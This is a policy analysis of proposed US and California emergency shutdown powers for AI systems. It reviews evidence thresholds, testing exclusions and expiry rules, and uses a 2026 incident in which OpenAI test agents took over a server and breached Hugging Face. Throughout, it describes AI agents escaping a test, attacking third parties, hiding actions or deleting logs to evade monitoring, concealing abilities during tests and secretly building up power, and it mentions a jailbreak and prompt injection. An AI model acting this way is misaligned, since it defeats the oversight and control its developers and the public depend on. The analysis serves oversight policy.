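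Suppose an AI system that manages intensive-care equipment starts killing patients in a dozen hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a third suspects a nurse. Although the deaths would be visible from the first day, a minister who had never considered that an AI system might cause them would see them as separate accidents. By the time investigators connected the deaths, many people would have settled on an explanation and others would have stopped following the story.

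Some sceptics would need far more than a serious accident to change their minds. In a study of forecasters who disagreed about AI, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe that threatened humanity at about 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise this to only 0.25 per cent after AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They expected a larger rise, to 1 per cent, if there were evidence that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They may, however, underestimate how they would react to a real disaster.

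According to one proposed list of conditions, an effective warning shot must happen early enough, be sudden and vivid, surprise people, and lead them to blame AI. It must also turn them against further AI development instead of making them more enthusiastic about it, and a suitable policy must be ready. Many events might therefore fail as warning shots.

Few events are likely to meet every condition. A 2015 cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline in the United States never reached the pipeline's control systems, but it caused fuel shortages and panic buying that millions of people could see. Even a similarly vivid attack by AI might lead governments to buy more AI for defence. After the Soviet satellite *Sputnik* shocked Americans in 1957, Congress spent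 much more on science and education to help the United States catch up.

The condition about turning people against AI development makes sense if the goal is to halt advanced AI, but it is too strict for some other purposes. A government that responded to an accident by inspecting test environments and requiring reliable shutdown controls might prevent the next one, even if most voters still liked AI.

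Someone can be prepared for an event and still be surprised by it, because they can think it unlikely yet know what it would mean. A minister might doubt that a model would try to copy itself to another company's computers, but accept that an attempt would show its developer had lost control. One report of such an attempt could change that minister's mind, while a colleague who had never thought about the question would be puzzled.

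### Which premises hold in which scenario

The verdicts in the table are judgements about hypothetical cases, and better monitoring could change several of them.

| Scenario | 1. Decisive period ends before large visible harm | 2. Evidence is ambiguous | 3. Governments hold back | 4. Nobody else acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed build-up | Yes, if concealment succeeds | Yes | Likely | Uncertain; the developer is the main hope |
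| Sabotage blamed on a human | Usually not | Yes, about who did it | No, but they may act against the wrong party | Possible, if the developer does not check its own records |
| Gradual loss of influence | Plausible | Yes, it resembles ordinary change | Likely, since no event calls for an emergency order | Uncertain; depends on early public resistance |
| Small failures that become normal | Uncertain | Yes, about the pattern | Likely for each incident | Partly; people fix each fault but may miss the larger danger |

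The second premise holds in all four scenarios, though people are uncertain about different things. In a concealed build-up they do not know that anything is wrong. After sabotage they know about the harm but not who caused it. In the two slower scenarios they may understand each change or incident and still not see where they are leading.

The full argument is strongest for a concealed build-up, where it depends heavily on whether AI systems learn to hide before they can do serious damage. If they can do the damage first, there will probably be clumsy attempts that people can learn from. If they learn to hide first, the developer may be the only one with any evidence, and it may look reassuring.

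A gradual loss of human influence may stay ambiguous until it is too late to act, but that would not show that governments were too slow to use emergency powers. Even a minister who fully recognised the danger would have no particular system to shut down. Preserving people's influence would take years of ordinary decisions about taxes, work and voting, most of them made while the economy appeared to be doing well.

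## What evidence should trigger an emergency order against an AI system?

Credible evidence that an AI system is acting outside its instructions should be enough for a brief, limited order, such as one that cuts the system off from the internet for a week. A long shutdown should need stronger evidence, because it does much more damage if officials are wrong. The American proposals of 2026 only partly follow this pattern. The AI Kill Switch Act would make officials wait for an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let them act earlier, but only against a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

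### The four proposals

None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are bills in the House of Representatives. The SAFE AI Act is an outline of a future bill. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California officials, recommends new state laws.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act outline | California report |
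|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Proposed (H.R. 9917) | Proposed (H.R. 9925), under revision | Proposed, not yet a bill | Recommendation only |
| **Harm threshold** | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; none for loss of control, concealment or resisting shutdown | Risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage | "Serious and immediate danger" | Catastrophic harm, or a serious risk of losing control |
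| **Is an imminent threat enough?** | No | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| **Standard of proof** | The Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Not in the sponsors' announcement | "Compelling" or "credible" evidence; accounts differ |
| **Who decides** | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Not in the announcement | State officials |
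| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Not in the announcement | 48 hours |
| **Court review** | Yes, on a petition within 60 days | Yes, with an expedited hearing first | Not in the announcement | Yes, but the order applies at once |
| **Expiry** | None | 45 days, then 90 | Not in the announcement | When the danger has passed |

The Kill Switch Act requires a "covered incident" to have occurred, but most kinds of covered incident need not involve harm. An incident would qualify if an AI system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down, hid an action from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million apply only to other unintended behaviour.

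Even the bill's supporters disagree about when it would let the government order a shutdown. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), one advocate says the government could do so when a serious incident occurs, and another says it could act on a credible risk of catastrophe. The first advocate is right, because the bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in a passage about controls that companies might have to build, such as a way to slow a system down. That passage doesn't give officials the power to order companies to use those controls.

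The sponsors also say the bill addresses the problem behind the June order against Claude Fable 5. But a jailbreak that might help hackers is a warning rather than a covered incident, so the government would probably still have needed to use export law.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm would have to come from a single incident. The model might help somebody make a weapon, might carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or might evade its developer's or user's control.

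The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may be easier to meet than it sounds. The definition covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material *risk* of the harm. On a literal reading, a risk that a model creates today would qualify even if the deaths were years away. A court might reject this reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant.

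Both bills could miss dangerous systems. The Kill Switch Act initially covers only developers that earn at least $500 million a year from their most expensive AI systems, so it would leave out a well-funded start-up without a product. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. The computing power needed for a given ability is falling quickly, as Barnett points out, so equally capable models could soon be trained with too few operations to be covered.

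Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. The changes they describe would not alter the emergency trigger.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have so far said more about what an emergency order would be for than about what evidence would justify one. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. Officials apparently would not have to wait for harm, but when they could act depends largely on what counts as "serious" and who has to prove it.

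California's proposal has the lowest threshold for an imminent threat, because a serious risk of losing control would be enough, without any estimate of deaths. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying the Anadolu Agency, says officials would need "compelling" evidence, while another account uses the word "credible". Documents from one whistle-blower might be credible, but officials would probably want technical confirmation before they called them compelling.

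CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the kill switch would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Asking the company to contain the system first is sensible if there is time. However, asking would not help much if the company wants to cooperate but has misunderstood what its system is doing.

California has a reporting law, SB 53, but no power to shut a model down. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. The law sets a high bar for what companies must report, and campaigners want it to cover more incidents like the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

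### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered Hugging Face?

The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the emergency power would not appear to cover an event identical to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of OpenAI's agents.

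The text supports this reading, but not conclusively. Red-teaming has to take place in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI's agents had plainly left one when they reached another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers other structured testing, which the bill does not define or restrict to controlled environments. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were still taking its test when they attacked, and the department could have replied that breaking into Hugging Face was not part of any test. Officials might have won that argument, but doubt about their authority would have given them a reason to wait.

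The breach cannot have prompted the original draft, because a copy on the website of the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor cited the breach when they introduced the bill ten days later. They probably had ordinary laboratory tests in mind when they wrote the exclusion and did not reconsider it after a test went badly wrong.

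It is reasonable to exclude some test results as grounds for an emergency order. Developers provoke models into lying or resisting shutdown so that they can fix the problem, and they would run fewer of these tests if each discovery could lead to a government order. But tests are also where developers are most likely to catch a model hiding its abilities.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules handle this better. Developers don't have to report deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but they may have to report deception that appears during a test of something else. The Kill Switch Act could similarly exempt only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. That would keep the exemption for ordinary red-teaming but not for a test in which the system attacks a third party's servers.

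### Control incidents and the word "uninstructed"

In October NIST, the NSA and CISA published the US government's first definitions of incidents in which an AI agent oversteps its limits. The agencies use the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI. The National Law Review summarises the two main terms:

- An **SI control incident** is one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures must be ones that define the agents' task or keep humans in charge.
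- An **SI control near-miss** is an event that stopped short of an incident, although one was about to happen or people could reasonably have foreseen it.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. For example, an AI agent might make an unauthorised payment, contact outsiders without permission or move machinery in a way it should not.

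An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Suppose a hospital's AI agent sends patient records to an unknown address. If a criminal caused this by hiding an instruction in a web page the agent read (prompt injection), the agencies would treat the action as instructed. If the agent sent the records on its own while pursuing its assigned task, the leak could be a control incident.

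Because the definition of a control incident depends on who was responsible, investigators have to establish what the agent did and also rule out a human attacker, which can be much harder. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but a criminal could have been giving the orders. Nobody could have confidently called it a control incident until OpenAI found the stolen credentials four days later.

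The distinction suits guidance about learning from failures, because a hijacked agent and a disobedient one need different repairs, but it would make a poor condition for an emergency order. The hospital needs to stop the leak in either case, and officials should not have to find out first whether a criminal caused it. A low bar for near misses does not solve this, since a near miss is also a possible *uninstructed* action.

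The bills depend less on distinguishing human misuse from a loss of control. A hijacked agent could meet the Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss of control if neither its developer nor its operator intended the goal it was pursuing. The FRONTIER Act covers both humans who misuse a model to make weapons and models that escape control, so the Secretary could act before deciding which kind of danger it was.

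### How the triggers would work in practice

The table applies each proposal to the Hugging Face breach and to two of the hypothetical failures that could stay ambiguous for longest.

| | Hugging Face breach | AI system secretly builds up power | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful, because of the testing exclusion | Yes, if somebody detects the concealment outside a test | No, if each system does what its owner wants |
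| FRONTIER Act | Report likely; order doubtful, because the harm was small | Possible, with evidence of a risk of mass harm | No, because there is no single incident |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Depends on the meaning of "serious" | Depends on what evidence the final bill requires | Unlikely |
| California report | Possible, if it showed a serious risk of losing control | Possible, with strong enough evidence | No, though other proposals in the report might slow it |

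In the Hugging Face case, faster reporting might have helped more than a power to shut models down. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal server. If that counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due on 7 July under California's proposed 48-hour rule and on 8 July under the FRONTIER Act, both before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

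But the FRONTIER deadline starts only when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. OpenAI's managers thought they were dealing with a security hole, so they might have decided in good faith that they had nothing to report.

Even a prompt report would probably not have led to a FRONTIER order. Commerce officials would have had to conclude on 8 July that agents that had crashed a server inside OpenAI might soon injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, and they would have had little evidence for that.

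The Kill Switch Act has an important advantage when a system hides its behaviour, because officials do not have to estimate how many people it might kill before acting. They could act if a deployed model deleted the logs of its own actions to escape monitoring, though somebody would first have to notice that the logs were missing.

None of the emergency powers suits a gradual loss of human influence. California's report also proposes a power that works more like ordinary regulation, a cap on the use of AI to design more powerful AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents this partly as a way to keep AI development visible to humans. A cap could apply for years, so it suits a slow change better than a shutdown order does, but it would do nothing about workers losing leverage to existing AI systems.

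### Does independent proof take too long?

Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants emergency orders to rest on objective, independently verified findings, and wants the powers themselves tightly limited. His case is strong because governments have often used emergencies as a pretext for repression, and the order against Fable 5 affected a company that the administration was already fighting. An objective test would make it harder to punish a company under the guise of safety.

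Officials may get proof only after the decisive period has passed. On 24 July, the day after it started looking, Anthropic linked its models to three break-ins. In September it was still revising its explanation of why they had happened. If officials had needed an agreed explanation before acting, they would have waited about two months, but an outsider with access to the records might have confirmed within days that the break-ins had happened.

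An objective test can be fairly quick if it concerns what a system did rather than why, such as whether it accessed a computer without permission or carried on after an instruction to stop. Frazier's standard works well for these questions but poorly for verifying that a system has a dangerous goal or that a catastrophe will probably follow.

Someone also has to be ready to verify the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed outside organisation, which would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers would still have to report incidents, but no outside verifier would have a duty to alert the Secretary.

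Verifiers may also be reluctant to upset their clients. Rif Saurous of the AI testing organisation METR told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters. The state's report suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

Independent review can come after an order as well as before it. The Kill Switch Act lets a company ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if officials do not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Like the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act allows quick action, but it gives companies more protection by requiring the Secretary to justify the order, and the evidence for it, at an expedited hearing soon afterwards.

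According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER order would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage officials from improvising with export law again, but it could create confusion if Congress passed both bills. Homeland Security might treat an incident as a loss of control while Commerce treated it as a catastrophic risk that only Commerce could address.

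On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech, and Cato replied with a warning about crying wolf. The warning is partly fair, because people stop listening after enough false alarms, and calling a whole technology an emergency does not identify a system to switch off. But giving a speech does not invoke emergency powers, and this one may have been meant to get Congress to pass ordinary laws. The boy who cried wolf was also right in the end. His village had only one alarm, so he could not report something suspicious without claiming it was a wolf.

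### Easy to report, harder to shut down

The WHO requires less evidence for a country to report an outbreak than for the Director-General to declare an emergency. The FRONTIER Act similarly makes a loss of control reportable even if it hurts nobody, but allows an emergency order only if there is a catastrophic risk.

A low threshold brings in many reports about harmless systems. Suppose a regulator receives 500 reports in a year, each about a different system, and five of the systems are seriously dangerous. A quick check correctly flags 90 per cent of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag about 29 systems, of which four or five, or roughly 15 per cent, would be dangerous. If prompt action would prevent the whole loss, a 15 per cent chance that a system is dangerous is enough to justify a measure that costs a tenth of the possible loss, but falls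 far short of justifying one that costs half.

This is why officials need measures between reading a report and shutting down a model. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The Kill Switch Act has a better range of measures, including limiting a system's speed or abilities and reverting it to an earlier version, but officials could order them only after an incident.

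A law could combine the two bills by letting officials take stronger measures as the evidence improves.

| Evidence | What officials could order | How long the order lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A report of an incident or near miss | Keep all records and answer questions | Until officials close the inquiry |
| Credible evidence that a particular system has overstepped its limits | Pause the activity or cut off internet access | One week, renewable if the cause is still unknown |
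| A preliminary finding that the system could do severe harm | Suspend the system or replace it with an earlier version | 45 days |
| A written finding that an independent expert has checked | Keep the system suspended | 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding |

The second row might have mattered in July. If OpenAI had reported the server takeover by 8 July, officials could have kept its agents off the internet until 15 July, two days after the real attack ended. This would have delayed OpenAI's test, but officials would not have had to predict mass casualties or understand why the agents had misbehaved.

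A shutdown is less drastic if officials can undo it. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model's weights after an order, so that it could restore the system if the order proved mistaken. The company would also have to warn users where practicable. A hospital or bank might depend on the model, and an abrupt shutdown could do more immediate harm than the fault that prompted it.

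### When should an order expire?

Automatic expiry protects companies from an official who is reluctant to admit a mistake. It may also make officials more willing to act early, since they are not committing to a permanent ban. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which would have been well within the FRONTIER Act's initial 45-day period.

The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders, so a company would depend on the department or a court to lift one. California's proposal would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that worked and to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed. These limits are useful, but a cautious official could keep saying the danger had not passed.

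An emergency order with an expiry date can still last too long if renewing it becomes a habit. The American national emergency over Iran began in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Requiring a fresh finding for each renewal makes this less likely, but it could also end an order too soon. A suspended AI system does nothing, so it produces no fresh evidence of danger. If officials needed a new incident to renew the order, a deceptive system could return to service simply because it had been switched off for 90 days.

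A better condition for renewal would be whether the developer has found and fixed the cause. The FRONTIER Act is a step towards this because it requires each order to state what would end it. The guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA suggests a practical test, in which developers check that their strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. A developer that had not found the cause would struggle to pass, while an innocent company would have a clear way to get its model back.

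### Rehearsing before the emergency

Officials can settle many arguments about evidence before a crisis. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes how China divides emergency management into prevention, warning, response and recovery. It suggests filling in the first two phases with a method that several AI companies already use, in which developers test models for dangerous abilities and decide beforehand what each result will require. For example, a government could decide that any model able to copy itself to an outside server must run without internet access, so that nobody has to debate whether this ability is worrying enough when a test reveals it.

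Such rules depend on reliable tests, and a model that recognises a test may hide the ability being tested. The rules also cannot cover everything. A plan written around self-copying, for example, might not have covered the messages that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May.

Planning for different kinds of failure reduces this problem. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examined how the US government would handle a system that escapes control, a foreign theft of model weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Events in 2026 loosely resembled the first and third scenarios, though the jailbreak of Fable 5 concerned hacking rather than biological weapons. Each scenario needs different evidence. Unusual network traffic, for instance, might reveal a theft but would reveal little about a jailbreak.

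A plan also has to get the evidence to someone who can use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report, treats escalation as a separate task from detecting a loss of control and containing it. OpenAI's staff detected their agents' misbehaviour on 27 June and had the means to stop the test, but no rule required them to report such a finding to someone with a wider view of the danger.

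Drills can expose these gaps and show whether a shutdown works. Days after OpenAI shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, it found another version still running. The Kill Switch Act would let officials verify a shutdown through inspections and system records, but only after they had issued an order. A company that practised shutting down every copy would find forgotten ones sooner, and officials would learn how long to allow for a shutdown when deciding how early to act.
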